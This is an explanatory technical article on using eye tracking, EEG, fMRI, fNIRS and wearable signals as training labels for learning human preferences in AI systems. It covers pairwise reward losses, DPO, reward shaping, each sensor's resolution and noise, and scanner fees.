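# Neural and Physiological Signals as Training Data for Learning Human Preferences

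## From a bodily signal to a training label

Preference learning teaches a machine learning system what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. Companies that build chatbots and image generators use it by showing people pairs of outputs, asking which is better and training on the answers. People also react physically as they compare outputs. Their eyes linger on one passage and skip another, the voltage at their scalp shifts, blood flow changes in parts of their brain, and their palms sweat. Researchers in robotics, human-computer interaction and brain-computer interfacing record these reactions and try to train systems on them, either in place of the person's answer or alongside it.

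A person asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet and receives two answers side by side. Answer A is long and recommends bleach, which ruins wool. Answer B is short and recommends blotting with cold water. The person reads both, notices the bleach, and prefers B.

### Learning from the click

In the usual set-up the person clicks on B. The click yields a pairwise preference, a record that a person prefers one of two options, and developers collect many thousands of them. To get from clicks to scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, gives each option a hidden strength and treats every choice as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a person picks B is

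P(B over A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A reward model is a model that produces these scores. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When both answers get the same score, this loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if B scores two points above A, and rises to 2.13 if A scores two points above B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to the carpet question would not change it, and a single score means little on its own. A heart rate measures the response to one answer, so someone has to turn it into a comparison before this loss can use it.

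The language model then writes answers, and the finished reward model scores them. The training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the expected score minus a penalty for making an answer much more probable than it was under the original model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the penalty for an answer y as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the current and original models, and β sets the penalty's strength.

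*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. This works because the best language model for a given reward has a known formula, set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for A and B. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the pairwise loss becomes a loss on the language model's own probabilities.

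Robots and game-playing programs usually learn from a reward that arrives as they act. In reinforcement learning an agent acts step by step and receives a single number, the reward, after each step. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write the quantity that the agent has to maximise as the return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents also keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the return that will follow if they take a given action in a given situation.

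Users give little explicit feedback, such as a rating or a click on a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3 per cent for the share of users who give it, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) adds that explicit feedback carries little information and depends on judgements after the fact. Implicit feedback is information that a system takes from a person's reactions without asking for a rating, as search engines have long done with clicks on links. Poole and Lee use "implicit" only for social cues such as facial expression or tone of voice, and call feedback from brain signals or heart rate "intrinsic", but much of the work on gaze and brain signals uses "implicit"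 for both.

### From event to label

Without the click, getting from the carpet question to a training label means that an event causes a reaction, a sensor records it, artefacts are removed from the recording, features are extracted, and a decoder turns those features into a label.

The system has to log the time of the event, which is whatever the person reacts to. This is easy when an image appears on a screen, but harder with a page of text, because the system can't tell when the reader reaches a particular word without an eye tracker. Some researchers therefore count back from the person's response. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG (electroencephalography, which measures voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp) while people judged generated images. They used the signal from 2.3 to 0.3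 seconds before the button press, leaving out the final 0.3 seconds so that the decoder would not pick up the finger movement. A product with no button would need another way to time the event.

The reaction then follows after its own delay, which is a fraction of a second for brain voltages and several seconds for blood flow. This delay matters most when an agent acts several times a second, because it becomes unclear which action the person reacted to. Poole and Lee describe TAMER, an early method for training agents by button press, which spreads each piece of feedback over the preceding actions according to how likely each one is to fall within the normal human delay.

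The sensor samples the reaction at a fixed rate. Chang and colleagues' webcam gaze tracking took about ten samples a second, and Zhang and colleagues took a thousand a second at each of 64 electrodes. Much of the signal is artefact, which comes from something other than the reaction of interest, such as a blink or a clenched jaw in an EEG recording. Filters remove some of the artefact, and researchers discard the worst stretches of the recording.

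The remaining signal is still a long stream of numbers, which many pipelines condense into features. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) count a fixation, a short period in which the eye rests on one place, whenever the gaze stays within one degree of visual angle for at least a tenth of a second. They assign each fixation to the left image, the right image or the prompt, then compute 23 features, including viewing time, returns to an image and switches between images. For text, *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) lists measures for each word, including the length of the first fixation and the total reading time.

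A decoder is a model that turns the recorded signal into a label or score. It learns from labelled examples, and what it decodes depends on where the labels come from. Chang and colleagues used the reader's choice between two answers. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate every image twice as satisfying or not, and dropped the trials in which the two ratings disagreed. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) had participants watch or steer a simulated robot, and labelled each of the robot's actions by how close it came to that of a near-optimal control program. They note that these labels may not match what the participant thought of the action. Labels from the participants avoid that problem, but people then have to press buttons many times before the decoder can work without this input. Collecting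 the labelled examples from the same person whose reactions the decoder will read is called calibration.

For the carpet question, the decoder might output a 0.65 probability that the reader prefers B. The system can round this to "B" or keep the number. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no reading of the EEG signals produced when a person notices an error wastes information.

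Suppose that every reader prefers answer B to answer A, and that the decoder mislabels this preference at random 35% of the time. The average pairwise loss is then lowest where σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.65, which is a gap of 0.62 between the scores, whereas correct labels would keep pushing the scores apart. B still scores higher, and more data makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Systematic errors are worse. If A is longer and the decoder favours whichever answer people spend longer reading, it will label A as preferred, and more data will not correct this.

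### Where the signal can enter

The most direct option is to replace the click with the decoded preference. Chang and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on features of gaze and mouse movement, and run DPO on the preferences it predicts. The later training steps don't have to change, which also means that the decoder's mistakes go straight into the training pairs.

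Alternatively, the click remains the label and the signal becomes an extra input to the reward model. GazeReward, the method in *Seeing Eye to AI*, works this way. A separate model predicts from the text how readers' eyes would move over each word. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so the method first aligns them. A small network then converts the gaze features into the form the reward model uses to represent words, and training uses the ordinary pairwise loss, as *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. Once the predictor exists, this synthetic gaze requires no sensor. However, it is identical for every reader of the same text, so it can't show that this particular reader preferred B.

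The decoded signal h can be added to the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error. Poole and Lee give the usual formula as r′ = r + βh, where r is the task's own reward and β is the weight of the human signal. EEG researchers have mostly decoded h from the error-related potential (ErrP), a change in the EEG shortly after a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, ErrPs are attractive because they arise involuntarily, so nobody has to interrupt the task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) combines ErrPs with a sparse task reward, which the agent rarely receives, and tunes the weight.

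The signal can also change the value target, with Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βh(s, a) for action a in situation s. Changing the reward affects the agent's estimates gradually, as learning carries the change back to earlier actions, while changing a Q-value alters the estimate for that action immediately. Santaniello and colleagues built both versions with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure blood-flow changes near the brain's surface.

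Santaniello and colleagues also tried using the decoded brain signal to weight stored experience. Many agents keep their past steps in a memory, the replay buffer, and train on samples from it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying important steps more often. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) gives a form of this in which the chance of drawing a step is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. A common choice of priority is the size of the agent's prediction error, and Santaniello and colleagues let the brain signal modify this priority. A decoding error may then make the agent train too often on the wrong steps, but it doesn't change the reward for any step. Developers could weight pairs of answers in a similar way. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that gaze could help identify unreliable annotations, and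 a developer could then multiply the loss for a doubtful pair by a number below one.

The last option does not train the generating model. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the decoder estimates the probability that a person is satisfied while they look at an image. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a second model receives the image and the prompts so far, criticises the result and writes a new prompt, and the image generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. In the carpet example, a similar system would show the reader answer A alone, detect dissatisfaction and produce something like B as the revision. The signal only determines whether to revise, so the second model has to infer what was wrong with A.

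### What the reaction may reflect

At whatever stage people use the decoded signal, they assume it is related to preference. A bodily reaction may reflect any of four things, and in the carpet example these do not all support the same answer.

Attention goes mostly to A, which is longer and stranger. Leiva, Traver and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing*, warn that people may attend to content because it is salient or outrageous, without finding it interesting. The person also notices an error in A, at the word "bleach", which counts against A but doesn't show whether B is any better. Arousal, how strongly a person is activated, may jump at the same word, but it might jump just as much at a good joke. Whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant is a separate quantity, called valence. Subjective value is how much the person wants each answer compared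 with the other. It is the only one of the four that favours B, and the only one that means the same thing as r in the pairwise loss.

These quantities overlap in a recording. In *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021) tried to separate two of them in EEG, the response to an outcome being better or worse than expected and the response to how surprising it is, whether better or worse. The first response still differs from value, because a very good answer would produce little of it if the reader fully expected that answer.

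An eye tracker would record a long reading time on A, perhaps with a long fixation on "bleach" and a jump back to it, then a shorter pass over B and some switching between the two. These data show visual attention, and a decoder has to infer the choice from them. EEG might show a voltage change within about half a second of the reader reaching "bleach", but it would be hard to separate from the voltages produced by ordinary reading and eye movement. This change most closely reflects surprise or noticing an error, though a decoder trained on ratings may also find traces of satisfaction in the EEG.

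Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps the haemodynamic response throughout the brain. This response is a change in local blood flow and oxygen that follows neural activity by several seconds, so the reader may be a sentence or two past "bleach" by the time the response to it peaks. But the scanner can locate the response, including in deep regions that decision researchers associate with subjective value. A wristband might pick up a slightly faster pulse and a little more sweat a few seconds after the word. Those are signs of arousal, which a phone ringing in the next room could also cause. Without a log of what the person was reading at that moment, researchers could not use the wristband data to link the change to A rather than B.

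## What each sensor records: resolution, noise and price

An eye tracker, an EEG cap, a brain scanner and a wristband could each pick up some trace of the reader noticing "bleach", but they differ in how precisely they can locate it in time and space. Temporal resolution is how close in time two events can be before the recording merges them. Spatial resolution is how close together two sources in the brain, or two places on a screen, can be before the same thing happens. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the reaction of interest divided by the size of everything else in the recording.

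Product pages tend to give the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, which buyers can easily mistake for temporal resolution. A sensor needs to sample at more than twice the frequency of the fastest change of interest. Sampling faster than that mostly records the same change in finer detail. For example, measuring skin conductance a thousand times a second doesn't shorten the second or more that sweat takes to reach the surface of the skin.

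### Eye trackers

An eye tracker films the eye. Most research models shine infrared light at the face and locate, in each image, the centre of the pupil and the bright spot where the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects the light. *RELAY* explains that the pupil looks dark if the light comes from beside the camera, because most of what enters the eye stays there. It looks bright if the light comes from the camera's own direction and bounces back off the retina. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the corneal reflection, whereas a small head movement shifts both together. The tracker can therefore use the distance and direction between the two to work out where the eye is pointing.

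To turn this into a position on the screen, the tracker needs a calibration separate from the one that fits a preference decoder to a person. The person looks at markers in known places, often nine, and the software fits a function from eye images to screen positions. The person then looks at a few more markers, which shows how far the recorded gaze lands from each. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) uses "inaccuracy" for this distance, "imprecision" for the scatter of repeated measurements from an eye that has not moved, and "data loss" for the share of expected measurements that never arrive.

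A more precise eye tracker may cost more without being more accurate. In *Eye tracker calibration*, Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024) compared the makers' figures for 15 trackers. Imprecision ranged from 0.01° to 0.35° and inaccuracy from 0.3° to 0.75°, with no relation between the two. They traced much of the inaccuracy to the pupil, whose centre can shift as it widens or narrows. The tracker registers this shift as a turn of the eye.

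Hooge and colleagues measured the effect by having three experienced participants look back at the same target 80 times. Under constant lighting, one participant's pupil changed by up to 0.44 mm between looks three seconds apart, and each millimetre of change moved the recorded gaze vertically by about one degree. Correcting for pupil size made the area covered by the recorded positions 22 to 50 per cent smaller. A second experiment, using a tracker that images the retina instead of the pupil, showed that people can return their gaze to a target very precisely, so the error does not come mainly from unsteady looking. Pupils also widen with arousal, so if the word "bleach" startles the reader, the recorded gaze may drift slightly off the word even though the eye has stayed on it.

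At a viewing distance d, an error of θ degrees covers a distance on the screen of

s = d tan θ.

Hooge and colleagues used a monitor 53 cm wide with 1,920 pixels across, or about 36 pixels per centimetre. For someone reading on it from 60 cm away, an error of half a degree is 0.52 cm, or 19 pixels. On a typical web page, with letters 8 pixels wide and lines 24 pixels apart, that is two or three letters sideways, which usually leaves the recorded gaze on the right word or its neighbour. Vertically, it is most of a line. If the reader looks at the middle of a line, a vertical error of just over 12 pixels puts the recorded gaze on the line above or below. An error of 2° is more than three lines.

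*Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025) reports that identifying single words requires an accuracy of 0.3° to 0.6° for a reader 50 to 60 cm away, and that most trackers are accurate to within 0.2° to 1.1°. Some participants reported errors of one to three lines even after calibration. In the carpet example, the tracker could probably show that the reader spent longer on answer A, but it would be much less reliable for showing that "bleach" was the word that held them up.

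Researchers can repair some of these errors by making assumptions about how people read. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) contains gaze recordings of people reading language-model answers. If a fixation landed to the right of the previous one but was nearest to a word on a different line, the software moved it back to the previous fixation's line. This works for someone who reads steadily from left to right, but it will also erase some real jumps, such as when a reader skims ahead to a word lower down and to the right. Skimming may be one of the better signs that an answer has lost the reader's interest.

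Studying choices between two large images requires far less accuracy from an eye tracker than studying reading. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) describes two imaginary researchers. One studies choices between a few large, well-separated options and mainly needs equipment that is easy to move. The other studies reading and needs accuracy above all, so the set-up has to hold the participant's head still.

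Errors in actual studies vary more than the makers' figures suggest. *Active Visual Semantics* (2026) used a nine-point calibration at every session and after every break. The mean calibration error was 0.27°, but the measured gaze had typically drifted by 0.44° when the researchers checked it before each picture. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a dataset of people examining pathology slides, the mean error was 1.07° in one experiment and 1.88° in another. A few sessions were worse, probably because the tracking drifted over long use. Fixation counts and durations remain usable after such drift, but fixation locations become less reliable.

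Trackers built into glasses let people move around but are somewhat less accurate. Niehorster and colleagues describe a study of pairs of people working together in which the glasses were off by 1.73° to 3.37°. The eyes and mouth of a partner 1.5 m away are less than 3° apart, so the researchers could tell only whether someone looked at the face, not which part of it. *An Eye-Tracking Dataset for Viewing Distance Categories in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) reports a lower median error of 0.70° for the Neon, a pair of glasses whose maker specifies 1.8°. However, that error was measured after an offset correction and during the same fixation in which the person looked at the calibration target, so errors later in a recording could well be larger. Consumer virtual-reality headsets also contain eye trackers, and one headset recording in *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (2026) was off by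 an average of 9.95° over its full length.

Webcams lack the infrared light and the close view of the eye, and their gaze estimates are commonly off by several degrees. An error of 4° is about 4 cm at normal reading distance. According to *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), the commercial platform RealEye doesn't report each participant's error in degrees or export the measurements needed to calculate it.

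Eye movements are fast enough for a tracker's sampling rate to matter. A fixation in reading lasts about a quarter of a second, in which a tracker running at 60 samples a second takes about 15 samples and a webcam running at ten takes two or three. The webcam may show which answer the person is looking at, but not how long the fixation lasted. *Vision toolkit part 1* explains that trackers also have latency, a lag between the eye movement and the time the tracker reports for it. Nyström and colleagues mention a case in which researchers eventually discovered that a filter in their equipment had been adding 25 milliseconds of latency. That hardly matters for measuring total reading time, but it would matter for aligning gaze with EEG.

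Poor data can also look like a difference in behaviour. Niehorster and colleagues warn that in studies of children, fixation durations can appear to change with age when only the recording quality has changed. A similar error can affect preference decoders used with adults. If reflections from someone's glasses interrupt the tracking, the software may split long fixations into short ones, and a decoder that associates long fixations with interest would then underestimate that person's interest.

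### EEG

EEG measures the voltage between electrodes on the scalp and a reference electrode. One neuron's current is too small to detect. The signal comes mostly from many thousands of neurons that lie side by side in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and receive input at the same moment, so their currents add up.

The voltage reaches the scalp almost instantly, so EEG can separate events a few thousandths of a second apart. Its spatial resolution is much worse, because the skull conducts electricity poorly and the voltage spreads out sideways on its way through the skull and scalp. Each electrode therefore picks up a mixture of many sources. At electrode j, the voltage is

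x_j(t) = Σ_k a_jk s_k(t) + n_j(t),

where s_k is the activity of source k, a_jk is how strongly that source reaches electrode j, and n_j is noise. Two neighbouring sources reach every electrode with almost the same strengths, so the recording shows their sum and very little about how much each contributed. There are also far more possible sources than electrodes, which means that many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same voltages. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by adding assumptions about anatomy, but they usually can't place a source more exactly than within a centimetre or more. As Leiva and colleagues note, this makes it hard to identify which areas of the brain produced a response.

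A decoder can tell "satisfied" from "dissatisfied" without locating the source of the signal, as long as the pattern across electrodes differs between the two. But if one brain region responds to how much the reader wants an answer and a neighbouring region responds to how surprising the answer is, EEG may blend the two signals, and a decoder trained on the blend could learn either.

A single event typically changes the scalp voltage by a few microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). Noise from the brain's unrelated activity is often several times larger, and a blink can produce a hundred microvolts or more at the forehead. Every eye movement also shows up in the recording because the eyeball carries a steady voltage between its front and back. Tense jaw and neck muscles add fast electrical activity that overlaps in frequency with brain signals, nearby wiring adds a hum at 50 or 60 cycles a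 second, and sweat makes the voltage drift slowly.

Reading is awkward to study with EEG because the eyes jump several times a second, exactly when the reader reaches new words. People move their eyes less when they look at one image in the middle of a screen or watch a robot arm.

Sampling rate is rarely the problem. The brain's response to an error lasts a few tenths of a second, and most of its power lies below about 10 cycles a second, so 250 samples a second would easily capture it. Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,000 samples a second, which allows for faster brain rhythms but would not make this slow response any clearer.

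### Blood flow: fMRI and fNIRS

Both fMRI and fNIRS rely on the haemodynamic response. Active neurons use oxygen, and nearby blood vessels react by widening and delivering more fresh blood than the neurons need. The vessels are slow. After a brief event the response begins within a second or two, peaks at around five seconds, and often dips slightly below its starting level before it settles. A common approximation for the main rise and fall is

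h(t) ∝ t⁵ e⁻ᵗ,

with t in seconds after the event. This curve peaks at exactly five seconds and stays above half its peak from about 2.8 to 8.1 seconds.

The responses to successive events also overlap. To a first approximation they simply add, so that the recording is

y(t) = Σ_k a_k h(t − t_k) + n(t),

where t_k is the time of event k and a_k is the strength of the response to it. If two events happen one second apart, then at the moment when the response to the first peaks, the response to the second has already reached 89 per cent of its own peak. The analyst sees one hump and has to guess how to divide it. Researchers get round this by leaving several seconds between events, or by varying the gaps so that different events overlap in different ways. Neither is easy with a page of text that a person reads at their own pace.

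fMRI measures the response magnetically. A strong magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water, radio pulses tip them over, and the scanner records the faint radio signal that they give off. Blood that has lost its oxygen is slightly magnetic and makes this signal fade faster. When fresh blood floods an active area, the signal there fades more slowly, and the image brightens by around one per cent.

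An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small boxes, usually two or three millimetres on each side, and produces one image of the whole brain every second or two. Its spatial resolution is far finer than that of EEG, and it can also record activity deep inside the brain. Each box still contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and blood draining through veins can shift the apparent location of the activity by a few millimetres. Scanners with stronger magnets can use smaller boxes, though the blood vessels limit how much this helps.

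A head movement of a millimetre or two puts different tissue into the same box, and the resulting signal change can easily exceed one per cent. Breathing and heartbeat also alter the signal, and slow sampling makes this problem worse, even though the response itself is slow. If the heart beats 1.1 times a second and the scanner takes an image every two seconds, each image falls at a different point in the heartbeat, which then appears in the data as a ten-second wave that looks very much like a haemodynamic response. Participants have to lie still in a loud, narrow tube, without any metal, and usually read from a screen through a mirror.

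fNIRS measures the same response with light. Sources on the scalp shine near-infrared light into the head, and detectors a few centimetres away pick up the small part that comes back out. Blood with oxygen and blood without it absorb different colours to different degrees, so two wavelengths are enough to work out the change in each. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used 690 and 830 nanometres. For each wavelength λ, the change in absorption is

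ΔA(λ) = [ε_O(λ) ΔO + ε_D(λ) ΔD] · L(λ),

where ΔO and ΔD are the changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin, ε_O and ε_D are known constants for how strongly each absorbs that colour, and L is the distance the light has travelled. Two wavelengths give two equations for the two unknowns.

Nobody knows L exactly, because tissue scatters light. According to Leiva and colleagues, scattering happens about 100 times as often as absorption. Light therefore takes an indirect path through the head, and in an adult it typically travels around six times the straight distance from source to detector. The detector collects light from a blurred, curved region, which limits spatial resolution to between one and three centimetres. Very little light returns from more than a couple of centimetres below the scalp, so fNIRS can't reach the deep areas that fMRI studies associate with subjective value.

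All of the light also passes through the scalp on the way in and out, and the scalp has its own blood supply. Santaniello and colleagues arranged the sources and detectors to suppress signals from the scalp and from movement. They also filtered out changes faster than 0.2 cycles a second, which removes the heartbeat. Blood pressure, however, naturally oscillates at around 0.1 cycles a second, and a filter that removed this would also remove much of the haemodynamic response. Hair blocks light too, which is one reason many devices, including theirs, sit on the forehead.

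Their recordings also show that sampling rate is a poor guide to how quickly a signal responds. They sampled their features 5.2 times a second, but the fastest change that passed their filter takes five seconds, or 26 samples, to complete one cycle. Doubling the sampling rate would not have made the response arrive any sooner.

The delay is harder to deal with. Santaniello and colleagues estimate it at five to seven seconds. They mostly cut the recording into windows of that length and gave each window the label that applied at its end, although the blood flow in a window largely reflects events from before its last few seconds. This does little harm in their task, because an agent that started to fail kept failing until the end of the episode, so the label rarely changed. If a single bad action occurred among good ones, the label would not match the response. In their later robot study,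 the team used four-second windows and left a proper treatment of the delay to future work.

The same researchers favour fNIRS over EEG for its finer spatial resolution, its portability and its tolerance of movement. They also propose using the two together. EEG could time the reaction to "bleach", and fNIRS could track a slower state such as mental effort over the whole answer.

### Wearables

A wristband usually contains several sensors, one of which measures skin conductance, or how easily a tiny current passes between two electrodes on the skin. Conductance rises with arousal because the nerves that control the sweat glands become more active, and sweat conducts electricity. The nerve fibres are slow and the sweat then has to fill the ducts, so conductance starts to rise one to three seconds after an event and peaks a second or more later. It can take many seconds to fall again, and if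 another event occurs in that time, its response adds to the first.

Conductance also depends on the room and on the skin. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* describes reporting standards that cover hand washing, the type of electrode and gel, temperature, humidity, and the rule for classifying a participant as a "non-responder". Fingers and palms respond much more strongly to arousal than the wrist does, but people need their fingers to type. When a strap slides or presses harder against the skin, the change in contact may make the reading jump more than a real response would.

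The optical pulse sensor shines light, usually green, into the skin and measures how much returns. Each heartbeat briefly pushes extra blood into the small vessels, and this blood absorbs more of the light. Software finds the resulting peaks in the signal and calculates the heart rate from the gaps between them. At 70 beats a minute, a new gap is available only every 0.86 seconds, however fast the sensor samples, but faster sampling helps to time each beat. Unless the software interpolates, a sensor that takes 25 samples a second can time a peak only to the nearest 40 milliseconds, and the gap between beats often varies naturally by about that much.

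After an event, one set of nerves can slow the heart within a beat or so, and another speeds it up over several seconds. People's hearts often slow briefly when something catches their attention, so when a reader notices "bleach", their heart rate might dip and then rise, or show a mixture of the two that a ten-second average would hide. Movement is the main source of error here as well. Each arm swing shifts blood and moves the sensor, so the software may report the person's walking rhythm as their pulse.

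Arousal can narrow the blood vessels in the hands, which cools the skin. This takes tens of seconds or longer, so the change can't be linked to a single sentence or image, and a draught can also cool the skin. The accelerometer measures movement and responds at once. Researchers use it mostly to find stretches where movement has spoiled the other signals, although fidgeting or reaching for the mouse may also carry some information.

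The whole body produces one pulse and one level of arousal, so spatial resolution does not apply to these sensors as it does to gaze or brain recordings.

### Research devices, consumer devices and fees

Research equipment normally gives access to the raw signal, and its makers publish enough about the processing for others to check it. Consumer devices often supply a processed number, such as a heart rate averaged over several seconds, and a software update can change how the device calculates it. A decoder trained on those numbers may stop working after the update.

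A consumer EEG headband has a few dry electrodes and goes on in seconds, whereas a research cap has dozens of electrodes and an assistant often has to put gel under each one. But a headband's electrodes usually sit around the ears and on the forehead, where blinks interfere most with the recording. Most headbands have no electrode near the top of the head, where the brain's response to errors is strongest.

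More expensive eye trackers are mainly faster and more precise. *Evaluation of the Tobii EyeX Eye tracking controller and Matlab toolkit* compared eight devices in 2016. Two cost around $100, the Gazepoint GP3 cost less than $1,000, and the EyeLink 1000 cost more than $25,000. The cheapest had an inaccuracy of 0.5° to 1°, compared with 0.25° to 0.5° for the EyeLink. The EyeLink could take up to 2,000 samples a second, while the cheap ones took 30 to 60. These prices are a decade old, and some of the makers have since left the market. Gazepoint still sells a successor, which iMotions' *Gazepoint GP3 HD* page lists at 60 or 150 samples a second, with the same inaccuracy of 0.5° to 1°.

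Universities rent out fMRI scanners by the hour, so almost nobody buys one for a preference study. The fee depends heavily on the user. At the University of Minnesota, CMRR's *Resource Rates* lists a three-tesla scanner, the standard strength for research, at $425 an hour for the university's own researchers and $725 for outsiders. The UCSD Center for Functional MRI (2025) charges $597 and $949. At Stanford, Lucas Center's *Scan Rates FY26* (2026) lists daytime rates of $600 for internal users, $924 for outside non-profits and $1,386 for companies. Martinos Center's *Core Services Fee Schedule*, for the year to 30 September 2026, lists $695 for internal users and $1,001 for outside academics. Washington University in St. Louis (2025) charges $838 for federally funded work and $1,422 for industry users, which would include a chatbot developer.

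Scanning is cheaper outside normal working hours. The Lucas Center takes a third off its internal rate in the evenings and at weekends. Washington University in St. Louis' *MRI Facility* page lists a regular rate of $690 an hour for federally funded studies, with 70 per cent off between midnight and seven in the morning. That discount would reduce the rate to $207 an hour, but participants would have to be willing to come in then and able to stay awake.

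University of Georgia's *Fees* (2025) lists $525 an hour for fMRI and $105 for a 256-channel EEG system, a fifth as much. In Toronto, Rotman Research Institute's *MRI Fee Schedule* lists $450 an hour for academic scanning, presumably in Canadian dollars. Adding EEG costs another $50, and an eye tracker or a Biopac unit, which records signals such as pulse and skin conductance, costs another $40 each. None of these fees covers the participant's time or most of the analysis, and the number of labels collected per hour affects the final cost at least as much.

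Figures in the table without a named source are typical values. The prices for fNIRS, consumer EEG and wearables are order-of-magnitude estimates, because they vary widely and many makers of research equipment quote only on request.

| Sensor | Quantity measured | Sampling rate | Delay of the reaction | Spatial resolution | Main noise | Setting | Equipment price or hourly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
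| Eye tracker (research) | Pupil position relative to corneal reflection | 60–2,000 per second | About 0.2 s | 0.3–1°, or 0.3–1 cm at 60 cm | Pupil size, head movement, drift | Desk, sometimes with a head rest | Under $1,000 to over $25,000 in 2016 |
| Webcam gaze tracking (consumer) | Eye position in ordinary video | 10–30 per second | About 0.2 s | Several degrees | Lighting, head movement | Home | No extra hardware |
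| EEG (research) | Scalp voltage, 32–256 electrodes | 250–1,000 per second or more | 0.2–0.5 s | Centimetres | Blinks, muscles, other brain activity | Laboratory | $105 per hour at the University of Georgia |
| EEG headband (consumer) | Scalp voltage, a few electrodes | 128–256 per second | 0.2–0.5 s | Too few electrodes to locate a source | As above, plus poor contact | Home | Hundreds of dollars |
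| fMRI (research) | Blood oxygen, through its magnetic effect | One brain image every 1–2 s | Peak at about 5 s | 2–3 mm, whole brain | Head movement, breathing, heartbeat | Lying in a scanner | $425–838 per hour internal or federally funded, up to $1,422 for industry |
| fNIRS (mostly research) | Blood oxygen, through absorbed light | 5–50 per second | Peak at about 5–7 s | 1–3 cm, outer cortex only | Scalp blood flow, hair, movement | Desk, with a cap or headband | Tens of thousands of dollars |
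| Skin conductance (both) | Sweat | 4–1,000 per second | 1–3 s to start, longer to peak | None | Temperature, humidity, electrode contact | Fingers in a laboratory, wrist elsewhere | $40 per hour as an extra at the Rotman Research Institute; hundreds of dollars for a wearable |
| Optical pulse and heart rate (both) | Blood volume in the skin | 25–100 per second | One beat to several seconds | None | Arm movement, loose strap | Anywhere | Tens to hundreds of dollars for a watch |
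| Skin temperature (both) | Heat at the skin | 1–4 per second | Tens of seconds or more | None | Room temperature, clothing | Anywhere | Usually part of a wearable |
| Movement (both) | Acceleration | 25–100 per second | Immediate | None | Movement unrelated to the task | Anywhere | Usually part of a wearable |

### Averaging, and why it rarely helps here

Neuroscientists have a standard way to deal with a weak signal, which is to repeat the event many times and average the recordings. Suppose that an error produces the same response s on every trial, and that trial i also contains random noise n_i with a standard deviation of σ. The average of N trials is

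s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)/N.

The response survives averaging unchanged. The noise partly cancels, because it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. If the noise on one trial is unrelated to the noise on the next, the variances add, and the sum has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, or a standard deviation of σ/√N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

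s√N / σ.

A response of 5 µV in noise of 20 µV has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5/20 = 0.25 on a single trial. Averaging 64 trials reduces the noise to 20/8 = 2.5 µV, which raises the ratio to 2. Doubling the ratio to 4 takes 256 trials in total.

This makes a large difference to a decoder. Suppose a decoder uses a single voltage to detect errors, which happen half the time, and the noise is normally distributed. Its best cut-off is 2.5 µV, halfway between no response and the full response. It would be right 55 per cent of the time with one trial, barely better than chance, and 84 per cent of the time with the average of 64 trials.

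The square-root rule also breaks down when noise is correlated across trials. If the correlation between any two trials is only 0.01, perhaps because of a slow drift, the noise in the average can never fall below 2 µV, and the ratio can never exceed 2.5. Averaging also blurs a response whose timing varies slightly between trials, which is likely when nobody knows exactly when the reader reached the word.

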